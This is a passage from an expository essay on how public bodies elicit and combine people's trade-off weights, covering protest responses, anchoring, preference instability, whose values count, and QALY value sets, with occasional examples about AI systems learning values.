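| Coverage of at least 60 | C, D | C |
| Speed of at least 50, then strict priority for coverage | A, B, C, E | C |
| No worse than E on either objective | B, E | B |
| At least 60 on both objectives | None | None |

Dropping people who refuse to trade is not entirely neutral, because it in effect assigns them a rate of exchange that they declined to give. Removing 20 refusers from an average of 100 people gives the same result as keeping them and assigning each one the average weight of the other 80.

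Counting a refusal as a very large weight keeps the refusers in the calculation, but someone has to pick the number. The choice hardly matters on the present front, because D wins whenever a point of coverage is worth more than about 1.57 points of speed. But suppose engineers discover a policy F at (80, 89), which has one point less coverage than D and 60 points more speed. The council then keeps D if a point of coverage is worth 100 points of speed, but switches to F if it is worth 50.

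Baron and Leshner suggest finding such numbers by asking about small harms or tiny risks and extrapolating. In an experiment on genetically engineered wheat, they looked at cases where people had said that no harm was acceptable, or that the wheat was unacceptable even without any. People still approved the wheat in 43 per cent of these cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 7.5 per cent when the chance was one in ten. But people may treat one in ten million as zero, in which case their approval is weak evidence of how they would judge larger risks. Baron and Leshner also acknowledge that people might not accept the extrapolation.

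Strict priority would keep D rather than F, however much speed F offered. Chang objects to such rankings with the example of a superficial friendship with the local butcher, consisting of forced pleasantries about children and the weather. The friendship has some value, but not more than a million dollars' worth of ordinary goods. So even if friendship is a higher kind of good than money, not every friendship is worth more than every sum.

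Chang's alternative is "emphatic" comparability. A close friendship may be better than any amount of money, although a slight friendship is not. For ambulances, this could mean that no gain in speed justifies leaving remote districts with coverage of 20, while a few points between 65 and 70 can still be traded for speed, a view that a floor on coverage represents well.

Farley (2012) gives a different reason for caution about exchange rates near a minimum. He argues that if an ecosystem service is essential to human welfare, it is inappropriate to value small changes in it close to the threshold where it might collapse. Remote coverage may have no such threshold, but if there is one, the council should set the floor above it.

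The floor of 60 on coverage selects C, which no linear weight can select from the whole front. O'Neill and Spash describe people who give something absolute priority only once they have a minimum standard of living. In the ambulance example, the equivalent is for the council to secure a speed of 50 first and then maximize coverage, which also selects C.

The level of the floor needs a separate justification. At w = 0.444, the weight from the choice experiment, a coverage floor of 55 selects B. Raising it to 56 excludes B and selects D, so one extra point on the floor reduces speed by 55 points. Choosing the floor is arguably a trade-off too. Residents can debate it in terms of what the service owes remote callers, but the council should see how much speed would be lost under each floor before setting one.

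If everyone can set their own floor, one person can still dictate the result. A resident who demands coverage of at least 91 eliminates every policy. Using the median of the residents' proposed floors would prevent this. If five residents propose 40, 50, 55, 60 and 91, the median is 55, and it would still be 55 if the last resident had proposed 100.

No available policy meets floors of 60 on both objectives. The council could pay for one that does, or lower both floors together until a policy meets them, which would select B at 55. If residents would accept floors that apply to the average, the council could also run B on four days out of five and D on the fifth, for an average of (64, 62).

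If none of these is acceptable, the council has to break somebody's floor, and the official's argument is strongest in this case. The refusals still contain some information, since B misses the coverage floor by 5 points while D misses the speed floor by 40. But concluding from this that B is the smaller wrong means comparing points of speed with points of coverage, which the refusers asked the council not to do.

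### Whether the public chose the weights

Suppose that the council surveyed 100 residents and 80 answered, of whom 48 prefer B to D and 32 prefer D to B. The council could announce that 60 per cent of valid responses favour B, but this would hide the fact that only 48 per cent of the people it asked said so, which is not a majority.

*Contingent valuation design and data treatment* (2008) argues that researchers widely design surveys so that people respond as economic theory expects, and exclude those who don't as having the wrong motives. The results then seem to confirm that the public thinks in trade-offs, partly because the researchers have removed people who do not. Whatever rule decides who is entitled to be counted, a person whom the council invited to answer should not be excluded for giving an unwelcome answer.

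There can be good statistical reasons to exclude protesters, although Frey and Pirscher regard it as undecided whether including or excluding them biases estimates more. But removing the bias would not make it true that the public chose. Even if the 20 refusers had the same values as everyone else, so that dropping them left w unchanged, they would not have agreed that the council should use w to decide.

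The council could make a more modest and better-supported claim by reporting that 80 residents accepted the question and that their average weight selects B, then saying how the other 20 view that policy. If 12 of them object only to making remote callers worse off than they are now, they have no objection to B, which does not do this. The remaining eight still object, and the council should publish their reasons with the result.

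## Whether people have stable weights to report

The 80 residents who accepted the council's question may not have had an answer to it before they heard it. Few people have considered how many points of remote coverage a point of speed is worth. One view of elicitation is that each resident already has a weight, which a survey uncovers with more or less error. Another is that residents work out a weight while they answer, so the survey partly creates the weight it measures. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, think survey designers should work as architects, building "a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists, uncovering values that already exist.

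If people have weights before the survey, two sound methods should rank policies in the same order, and irrelevant numbers should not change the answers. The same person should also give the same answer a week later, apart from random slips.

### Choosing and pricing

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* that people can prefer one option when they choose and another when they name a price. They asked 173 male students to choose between imaginary bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

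Students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they later put a higher price on the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6 per cent of the time. Carelessness alone should not favour one direction so heavily. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, since students who reversed had rated their original preference as strongly as those who didn't (3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4).

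Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. In their second experiment, the size of the prize affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

Real money reduced the effect but did not remove it. When 14 students played the bets for cash and had two chances to reconsider, they still reversed in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safer bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. They also recorded an interview, after one experiment, with a student who had chosen the safer bet three times and asked a higher price for the riskier one three times. He said he was satisfied with his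 bids and his choices.

Public goods can produce reversals too. Gregory and colleagues describe studies in which people favoured cleaner air when they chose between it and a better camera or video recorder, but favoured the consumer good when they priced each separately. A resident might choose policy D over B but offer to pay more for B. A choice experiment and a contingent valuation survey would then give different weights for the same person.

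### Arbitrary anchors and orderly answers

Anchoring affects what people will pay even when the starting number is plainly irrelevant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. The table gives the average maximum for two of the products.

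| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Keyboard price ÷ trackball price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | 1.9 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | 2.3 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | 2.2 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | 2.1 |

Both prices at least tripled from the lowest fifth to the highest, but the ratio between them showed no clear trend. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball.

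Ariely and colleagues use the term "coherent arbitrariness" for answers that are consistent with each other but depend on an arbitrary first answer. In their example, someone might find any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for an ordinary bottle of wine. If she is first asked whether she would pay $25, she may say yes or no for no particular reason, but she will then make her later answers fit the first. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that people had a preference before the survey.

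An older experiment that Gregory and colleagues recount shows the same thing for deaths. People rated the seriousness of a death from each of 34 causes relative to a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, so the implied values were about $910,000 and $8,900. Across all the causes, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.94.

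Trade-off weights are ratios, and the ratios in these results stayed stable because each person had the same anchor for everything. Ratios can change when the anchors differ. In the earlier contingent valuation example, one group valued speed at $2.00 a point and a separate group valued coverage at $2.50 a point. If an anchor shown only to the coverage group doubled its answers, a point of speed would appear to be worth 0.4 points of coverage. That would lower w from 0.444 to 0.286 and select D instead of B.

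A random number would probably not have such a large effect. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies in *Anchoring in Economics* and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments reported. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) describe earlier results on preferences as inconsistent in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*. However, Li and colleagues found larger effects for non-random anchors and for studies outside the laboratory. The price in a public survey is a non-random anchor, since people may reasonably take it as a clue to what the programme costs.

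### The same question on another day

Under McFadden's version of the choice model, someone who faces the same choice twice should answer the same way. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. For the larger of two studies, the researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of the 52 who completed at least 300 questions.

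In three easy cases, people made their own most frequent choice at least 99 per cent of the time. In three controversial cases, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time on average. Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would score about 59 per cent, so people's answers were far from random, but only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

Neither slips of the finger nor haste explains the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time, and they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They changed their answers most often when the weights fitted to those answers gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues note that such people may be indifferent between the patients, in which case they can choose differently on different days without changing their values. Changing answers on close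 calls is therefore compatible with the archaeologist's view.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person, from different days, agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent. This small gap, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising, understates how far people agree with themselves. The models used to compare days were fitted to only 60 questions each, whereas those used to compare people were fitted to all of a person's sessions. Even for a simulated participant who followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

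A larger study followed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, and found that they departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. The fitted models agreed slightly less as more time passed between sessions. Some people came to rely on fewer characteristics of the patients, while others kept changing how much each characteristic counted. (The researchers split the sample at the median to form these groups, so the size of the groups doesn't show how common instability is.)

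Keswani and colleagues point out that people who stop considering some characteristics may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to them. Their later answers are more trustworthy only in the second case, and their choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

Random wavering, like other noise, mostly does not change w, but a change in how people weigh the objectives does. Wavering is still a problem for adaptive surveys such as the one on heart transplants, which deliberately ask about close calls. If someone makes their usual choice 86 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent, the chance that they do so ten times in a row is only 22 per cent. A method that permanently discards some weights after each answer could therefore easily discard the right ones.

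### Whether a constructed weight has authority

A councillor who has read this evidence might object to using w at all. She might argue that a preference can give the council a reason to choose one policy over another only if residents had it before the survey. Residents constructed their weights during the survey, so she would conclude that the weights give the council no such reason and that it might as well have picked w itself.

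Her claim about residents is only partly right. The wine buyer in Ariely and colleagues' example would refuse to pay $40 whatever her social security number. Similarly, a resident may be sure before the survey that a point of speed is worth between a quarter of a point and two points of coverage, but have no view about where in that range it falls. Those limits put w between 0.20 and 0.67, which already rules out policy A. The resident constructs only the exact figure while answering the survey. This account fits the preference reversals less well, because the students reported firm preferences and still changed them when the question changed.

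Preferences that people form only when asked can still count. A juror has no opinion about the defendant before the trial, and a patient may have no preference between two drugs until a doctor describes them, but the verdict and the patient's choice count because of how each was reached. The claim that only prior preferences count is therefore too strong. It is appealing because a designer whose wording determines the weight has in effect chosen the policy.

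Prior preferences can also lack authority. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape what people want, notes that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or because of illness. The problem with the keyboard prices is that no student would accept a social security number as a reason for paying more, not that the prices were new.

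A considered judgement that people form through a good process can therefore have authority even if they did not hold it beforehand. It is harder to say what makes a process good. Kanwal and Tran say that people should endorse the resulting values on reflection, and that the process should inform them properly and not manipulate them. Gregory and colleagues propose five criteria for surveys: a method should cover the several dimensions of a good, give people little reason to refuse, exclude irrelevant considerations, leave technical facts to experts, and ask the question that the decision depends on.

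To meet these criteria, they would replace a large sample with fewer than 100 people in small groups that represent different interests. The groups would list what matters to them and rate improvements on each item against improvements on the others, while an analyst checks that the ratios are consistent, as in the analytic hierarchy process.

That check catches contradictions, but people can pass it by fitting all their later answers to an arbitrary first one. People can also endorse their answers too easily, like the student who was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. A better test would be to show residents where their answers conflict and ask which one they want to keep.

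The choice of process also affects which values people express. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, credits structured methods with improving people's thinking, but warns that they may discourage participants from mentioning moral or spiritual values that could sound "flakey". In Satterfield's experiments, stories and images helped people express a wider range of values unrelated to cost or usefulness. Excluding considerations as irrelevant raises a similar problem. Gregory and colleagues give the example of who caused the pollution, which American law treats as irrelevant to the value of the damage, though many respondents would disagree.

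Two well-run processes could therefore give different weights, say 0.36 and 0.48, and neither could be singled out as what residents really think. The council could still have good reason to follow the process it committed to in advance, much as a court accepts a jury's verdict even though another jury might have decided differently.

### What group discussion changes

Several researchers have suggested using discussion to improve constructed values. Lienhoop and MacMillan (2007), in *Contingent Valuation: Comparing Participant Performance in Group-Based Approaches and Personal Interviews*, tested this in Iceland, where the government was considering hydroelectric schemes in a wilderness. They held six group meetings with 53 people and interviewed another 62 individually. Everyone received the same information folder. The meetings lasted up to an hour and a half, and participants wrote down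 their answers privately at the end. People who welcomed the schemes said what they would pay for them, and those who preferred the wilderness said what compensation they would accept. The sums are in Icelandic krona (1,000 krona was about €11).

| | Group meetings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, median | 12,500 | 4,000 |
| Payment, mean | 21,326 | 6,377 |
| Compensation, median | 50,000 | 25,500 |
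| Compensation, mean | 780,107 | 86,328 |
| Protest responses | 3.8% | 16.1% |
| Did not name a sum of their own | 22.6% | 37.1% |
| Showed signs of disengagement | 5.7% | 46.8% |

The answers changed a great deal and in some ways improved. More people managed to answer, and fewer protested. Four characteristics, including income and strength of opinion, explained about half of the variation in the compensation people asked for in the meetings, but almost none of it in the interviews. This suggests the group answers were less haphazard, though each analysis used fewer than 25 people, and the researchers found no such relationship for payments.

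The comparison can't show that discussion caused the improvement. Lienhoop and MacMillan paid the group participants €20 to €25 and recruited them in advance, but approached the interviewees in parks and an airport. They also ran the sessions themselves and judged who seemed disengaged, counting time pressure as one sign.

It also can't show that the group answers were closer to what people would really pay or accept, as Lienhoop and MacMillan acknowledge. An earlier study of wild geese, led by MacMillan, found lower payments in groups than in interviews, so discussion doesn't push values in one consistent direction. Lienhoop and MacMillan suggest that people already knew more about geese and, after a discussion, took their budgets more seriously.

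Participants in Iceland gave their final answers only once, so the study can't show whether discussion makes values more stable. The ambulance council could find out by asking both discussion groups and interviewees again a month later. It should also use more than one moderator to check whether w depends on who led the meeting, since that would be another arbitrary influence.

### Choosing a policy with unstable weights

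An unstable weight changes which policy is chosen only if it crosses a switch point. If residents' answers give a weight of 0.42 one week and 0.60 the next, or 0.42 in a choice experiment and 0.60 after a discussion, both weights fall between B's switch points of 0.389 and 0.70, so the council can run B without knowing which weight is better.

The range that the council checks should cover more than sampling error. The choice experiment's 95 per cent interval for w, from about 0.35 to 0.51, reflects only the variation expected between samples of people asked the same questions. To find out how much answers also depend on the questions and change over time, the council could randomly assign people to different methods, question orders and starting prices, and ask some of them again later.

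If the range is still 0.35 to 0.51 after all this, A can't win, so more questions about A and B wouldn't help. It would be more useful to ask whether residents would give up 55 points of speed for 35 points of coverage, which is the difference between B and D. Gregory and colleagues recommend using a first analysis this way, to find which weights strongly affect the result and then ask more about those.

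Repeating the question helps if people waver at random. Someone who makes their usual choice 86 per cent of the time will make it at least twice in three attempts about 95 per cent of the time. If they have changed their mind, though, the majority answer may be out of date, so the survey should also ask for their reasons.

If both B and D remain possible, the council can compare how much weighted score it would lose by choosing wrongly. At w = 0.35, choosing B instead of D loses 3.5 points, equivalent to 10 points of speed or about 5 of coverage. At w = 0.51, choosing D instead of B loses 10.9 points, equivalent to about 21 points of speed or 22 of coverage. B is therefore the better choice for a council that wants to limit its largest possible loss, but D is better for one that is fairly sure w is near 0.35.

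Policies B and D score almost the same at weights close to 0.389, so residents with those weights have little to lose by their own standards, whichever policy is chosen. Callers may have a lot to lose, because one policy is 55 points faster than the other. Boerstler and colleagues make the same point about kidney patients, who are not indifferent even when the person deciding is.

Gregory and colleagues also suggest returning to groups that disagree to see whether small changes in their weights would bring the results closer together. This could easily become pressure to change those weights. A council that keeps asking until w rises above 0.389 has chosen B itself. To avoid this, it should fix the number of rounds in advance and question people on both sides of the switch point equally.

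## Who should have a say

The council still has to decide which people to question, however carefully it questions them. Suppose the ambulance service's managers want a w of 0.75, its paramedics want 0.60, people who called an ambulance last year want 0.35, and residents as a whole want 0.45. Policy A is best under the managers' weight, D under the callers', and B under the other two. Each group can give a reasonable argument for using its own weight.

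### Interests and judgements

In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) uses "standing" to refer to whose values count. Baum distinguishes this from considering what is good for someone, which a policy can do without asking for their views. An AI system that advances people's interests does not necessarily follow their values, because people don't always value what is good for them and they also value other things.

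For the ambulance service, the objectives determine whose interests count, and the weights reflect the judgements of those who have a say. Remote coverage includes every remote caller, so a newborn who stops breathing counts as much as an adult, even though the newborn has no opinion about w. An injured horse doesn't count, because the designers defined coverage in terms of people. A retired paramedic who has moved abroad might have her judgement counted because she is an expert, although no policy will affect her.

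About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but Baum argues that leaving out children's judgements may do little harm because parents care a great deal about how their children fare. Future people have weaker protection, since studies usually find that people value future events less than present ones. There may also eventually be far more future people than present ones. Animals can't answer questions about their values, and although researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, they need sweeping assumptions to infer what it wants. Baum gives the example of a robot that manages livestock. If it learns its values only from people, it may continue the cruelty of factory farms, or make it worse by replacing farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals.

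One remedy is to appoint a proxy to speak for those who can't. A newborn's proxy can say with confidence that a fast ambulance is good for her, but any figure he gives for how much speed she would give up for strangers' coverage is his own judgement, because she has no view to report. It is therefore safer to protect such groups through the objectives, for example by adding one for the service's carbon emissions, although someone still has to decide how much weight that objective gets.

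### Four claims

People can normally decide how to use what they own, so the owner of a self-driving car may expect to choose how it drives, but other people bear some of the consequences. Baum cites a study in which a self-driving car's energy use per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on its programming. Fast driving suits the occupants, while slower driving pollutes less, so if the car learns only from its occupants, nobody else has a say. A defender of owners can reply that owners should choose within limits set by others, such as speed limits and fuel taxes, which is a good answer where those limits cover the main harms.

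Ownership is a weaker reason to let a public agency choose the weights, because the agency holds its resources on other people's behalf. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, designed a method for learning the values of an agency's leaders. Their main case is Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and only 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. They describe the policymakers' role as balancing the conflicting interests of the people they serve in a way that fits the policymakers' own values. Those leaders' authority comes from their office, not from owning the housing, and its legitimacy depends on how well they can be held to account.

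The case for giving experts a say is that they understand what policies do. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who influence housing policy in Los Angeles, some of whom had been homeless. The researchers argue that policymakers are well placed to comment because they are used to thinking about the whole system.

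But knowing what a policy does is different from knowing what its results are worth. A committee in Los Angeles found that Black clients received supportive housing at equal or higher rates than other groups, yet returned to homelessness at much higher rates. Johnston and colleagues report that a matching system is very unlikely to equalise both the rates at which racial groups receive housing and the rates at which they leave homelessness for good. Experts can find this conflict in the data, but their expertise doesn't settle which kind of equality matters more. They may also have professional interests, as the organ recovery staff did in the lung exercise. Expertise in ethics doesn't solve the problem either. Baum points out that the philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

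Facts and values are hard to separate in practice, since someone who misunderstands what a policy does may choose a weight that defeats her own aims. This is a good reason to have experts explain the policies and correct mistakes before anyone is asked to choose weights. It is also the best argument for using the experts' own weights, but a poor one.

The third claim rests on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which is attractive but hard to apply. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone affected by an AI system as a stakeholder, which often means the public at large. If all of them have an equal say, people with a slight stake can outvote people whose lives depend on the result. If only the heavily affected have a say, they can decide how to spend everyone else's money. The natural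 response is to give more influence to those with more at stake, and Bachmann and colleagues accept that groups may deserve different weights, but someone then has to judge the size of each group's stake before anybody votes.

The general public's claim rests on democratic authority. A public service acts in citizens' name and spends their taxes, so they should control it as equals. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Baum, says programmers don't deserve "to cast a vote larger than anyone else" on how an AI system behaves. The familiar objection is that a majority can do serious harm to a minority. If 85 per cent of residents live in the city, they can choose policy A and leave the remote districts with coverage of 20. Defenders of majority rule can answer that voters may protect minorities in advance, for instance by setting a minimum level of coverage, but a majority can also lower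 that minimum later.

The ambulance council can accept more than one claim. Remote callers can best judge whether "reached within 20 minutes" is the right measure, and engineers and paramedics can best predict what each policy will do, but this knowledge gives none of them special authority over w. Because the service is public, the case for asking all residents about w is stronger than the case for asking any one group, provided a floor protects the people with the most to lose.

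### The food-donation study

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), let groups with different claims to a say design a working system together. The system was for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the neediest places might mean longer drives, so the designers had to decide how much extra driving greater need would justify.

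The 23 participants (counting a couple who took part together as one) came from four groups: staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Everyone except the staff had answered an email from the non-profit. All but one participant were white. The researchers modelled each person's views using eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area, the size of the recipient organisation and the time since it last received a donation.

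The study used two methods to elicit weights. In one, participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and a computer fitted weights to the answers, much as in a choice experiment. In the other, participants wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor. Fifteen people completed both and then compared the two models without being told which was which. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. One man kept his rule after learning which was which, although it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers to new questions, compared with 90 per cent for the fitted model. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

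One of the non-profit's administrators expressed two different sets of priorities. Her scoring rule favoured fairness, with high scores for poverty and low income. Her answers to the paired questions put more weight on travel time, because the questions made her think about the day-to-day work of finding drivers. She chose the model fitted to those answers, saying that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A council that asked only one kind of question would have recorded only one of these sets of priorities.

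For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. All but one of the participants who discussed how to divide the votes thought some groups should have more than others. The table shows the average shares they proposed.

| Group | Participants | Share of votes | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
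| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

If every participant had had one vote, the staff would have had 13 per cent of the total. Participants gave them more on grounds of competence, because they run the service and know the whole of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors themselves, gave donors the smallest share because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. Under these weights, the administrator with two sets of priorities controlled about 15 per cent of the vote, so her choice of model counted for more than the choices of all six donors combined.

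The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that the study was about how the service operates, and that these clients usually don't know where their food comes from. The non-profit also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Eight staff members of the recipient organisations spoke for the clients instead, including one who worked at an animal shelter.

Clients' unfamiliarity with deliveries is a fair reason not to ask them how far volunteers should drive, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the other decisions, since they know more than most about going without fresh food. Donors still received 11 per cent of the vote, although their involvement ends once the food is collected. The privacy problem was real, but pantry staff could have passed on an invitation. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in later work.

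The researchers tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. It spread donations more evenly than the staff had, and the half of organisations that received the least got about 20 per cent of donations instead of 5 per cent. The median poverty rate in the recipients' areas rose from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, while the median distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. Because the system did better on both need and distance, many other divisions of the votes might also have beaten the old practice. The test is good evidence for replacing the manual system, but it provides little evidence on whether staff should have 46 per cent of the votes.

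Participants said the process made the system fairer and increased their trust in it. One volunteer, however, still called the algorithm fair but trusted the organisation less after she saw that the staff's models gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food.

### Who decides who decides

The participants in Pittsburgh set the voting shares themselves, but only after the researchers had chosen who would take part. Baum's point that someone must first decide whom to consult applies here too, and designers can't leave that decision to the AI system.

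Bachmann and colleagues want each group's weight to be decided democratically too, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would still have to choose the council's members, and Baum's argument shows that no procedure can justify its own starting point. The council may still be an improvement, because some starting points are easier to correct than others. An elected body that people already accept can make the first choice openly, and those it leaves out can then argue for admission.

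The people who decide whose values count, and how to measure and combine them, can also manipulate the outcome. Baum's 2024 paper describes manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values to get a result the manipulator prefers. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or draw voting districts in their favor. Others can act after the system is running, by forcing a rival group to assimilate or, at the extreme, by killing its members. If an AI system followed the values of everyone currently alive, the victims' values would no longer count.

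People can also manipulate the outcome simply by taking part, or by controlling who does. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to post obscenities. In the ambulance case, a council that wanted policy A could favour it by holding its survey in the city centre on weekday mornings, even if everyone answered truthfully.

Baum notes that some manipulation under this broad definition is good, such as teaching ethics, which also changes people's values. Designers therefore need a separate standard for which influence is acceptable. They can't derive it from society's combined values, because the standard affects those values.

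Baum suggests that designers could avoid these difficulties by choosing an ethical framework themselves. The obvious drawback, which Baum acknowledges in an earlier paper, is that only the people who choose the framework then have standing. A better response is to make rigging harder. The council can announce who counts before seeing any weights, give a reason that would apply whichever policy won, and publish each group's weights separately. If the city's weight selects A and the remote districts' weight selects D, everyone can then see how much the choice depends on who was asked.

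### Patients or the public

Health economists have argued for decades about whether patients or the general public should say how bad an illness is. The answer affects which treatments a health service pays for. Many services measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply the length of life by a value for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One way to find this value is the time trade-off method. If someone thinks ten years with an illness is as good as eight years in full health, life with that illness has a value of 0.8. The value is a trade-off weight between length and quality of life.

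*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) collected the arguments from 82 articles. The main case for patients is that they know what the illness is like. Healthy people tend to focus on what they would lose and forget how well people adapt. The main case for the public is that taxpayers or insurance payers fund the treatment, and that patients have a vested interest in the result.

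Both sides cite adaptation. Some adaptation is plainly an improvement, as when a wheelchair user becomes skilled at getting around. But a patient may also report a good life because he has stopped hoping for things he can't have. His report then accurately describes how he feels, but it is a doubtful guide to how much a cure would be worth.

It isn't even clear which answer would benefit patients, because using their values could make cures look less worthwhile and saving patients' lives look more so. Suppose the public values a condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8. A cure that lasts ten years is worth 4 QALYs on the public's values and 2 on the patients'. An operation that saves the life of someone with the condition, and gives them ten more years with it, is worth 6 QALYs on the public's values and 8 on the patients'.

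The gap is usually much smaller than that. In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) combined 30 studies and found that patients gave values about 0.05 higher than the general population did with the time trade-off, and 0.04 higher with a simple rating scale. A third method, which uses gambles, showed no clear difference. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no overall gap. Peeters suggests that the earlier review may have erred by treating several results from the same people as independent.

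The gap depends heavily on what people are valuing. In the time trade-off studies, it was 0.02 when patients and others valued the same written description, but 0.24 when patients valued their own health. The larger figure is uncertain because it comes from only three comparisons. But it fits the distinction that *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* draws between whose values to use and whether people should value their own state or an imagined one. Patients are also members of the public, and a public survey can ask people about their own health.

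Countries differ on whose values to use. Helgesson and colleagues report that Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency prefers values from people who have the condition. In the UK, NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, requires values from a representative sample of the population. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A table of the public's values, called a value set, then converts their answers into a number.

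The UK kept this division of labour in 2026 but changed the values. Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that on 27 August NICE confirmed it would adopt a new value set, replacing one based on data from the early 1990s. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) derives the new set from interviews with a representative sample of the public, which used the time trade-off to value 102 health states. Patients and members of the public also helped shape the study's design.

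OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary by health economists, reports that the new values are higher on average and closer together. An extra year of life with an illness therefore tends to count for more, and relief from the illness for less. NICE looked at 39 past decisions. In all 17 decisions on cancer drugs, the drug became better value for money. In all 11 on drugs that improve life without extending it, for conditions including migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, the drug became worse value. The cost per QALY of these 11 rose by 59 per cent on average, which is equivalent to a fall of about 37 per cent in a drug's measured benefit if its cost stays the same.

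In its equality assessment, *Modular update* (2026), NICE accepts that the change is likely to have a disproportionate adverse effect on some disabled people. It defends the new values as a more accurate picture of what society cares about, and plans to remind its committees that they can be flexible. This defence is sound if the public is the right group to ask, but someone who thinks patients should set the values will reply that NICE has measured the wrong people's views more accurately. The 59 per cent figure doesn't settle that dispute, since both the old and the new values came from the public, but it shows how much the choice of weights can affect people who had little part in making it.

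### Consumers, citizens and the veil of ignorance

The same people can also answer differently depending on the role they are asked to take. OHE points out that researchers building a value set ask people to imagine their own health, whereas researchers studying health priorities ask how the health service should use its resources. When asked the second kind of question about end-of-life care, many people would rather improve the quality of patients' remaining time than extend it. The new value set, built from the first kind of question, tends to favour drugs that extend life.

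Economists distinguish between people's roles as consumers and as citizens. *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, 2017) used choice experiments to compare how people trade off travel time and road safety in each role. Participants chose a route for their own journey as consumers and recommended a road project to the government as citizens. They gave safety more weight relative to time when they chose as citizens.

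Part of the reason may be that the same trade-off looks different at different scales. Suppose a faster route saves five minutes and adds a one in ten million chance of death. Most drivers would take it without hesitation. If drivers make ten million such trips a year, they save about 95 years of travelling time in total, and on average one more person dies. The trade-off between time and risk is the same on each trip, but a government that recommended the route would have to defend a death.

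Some people want different things in the two roles. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while a car that followed her stated view of how she ought to drive would save energy. One could argue that either car follows her real values.

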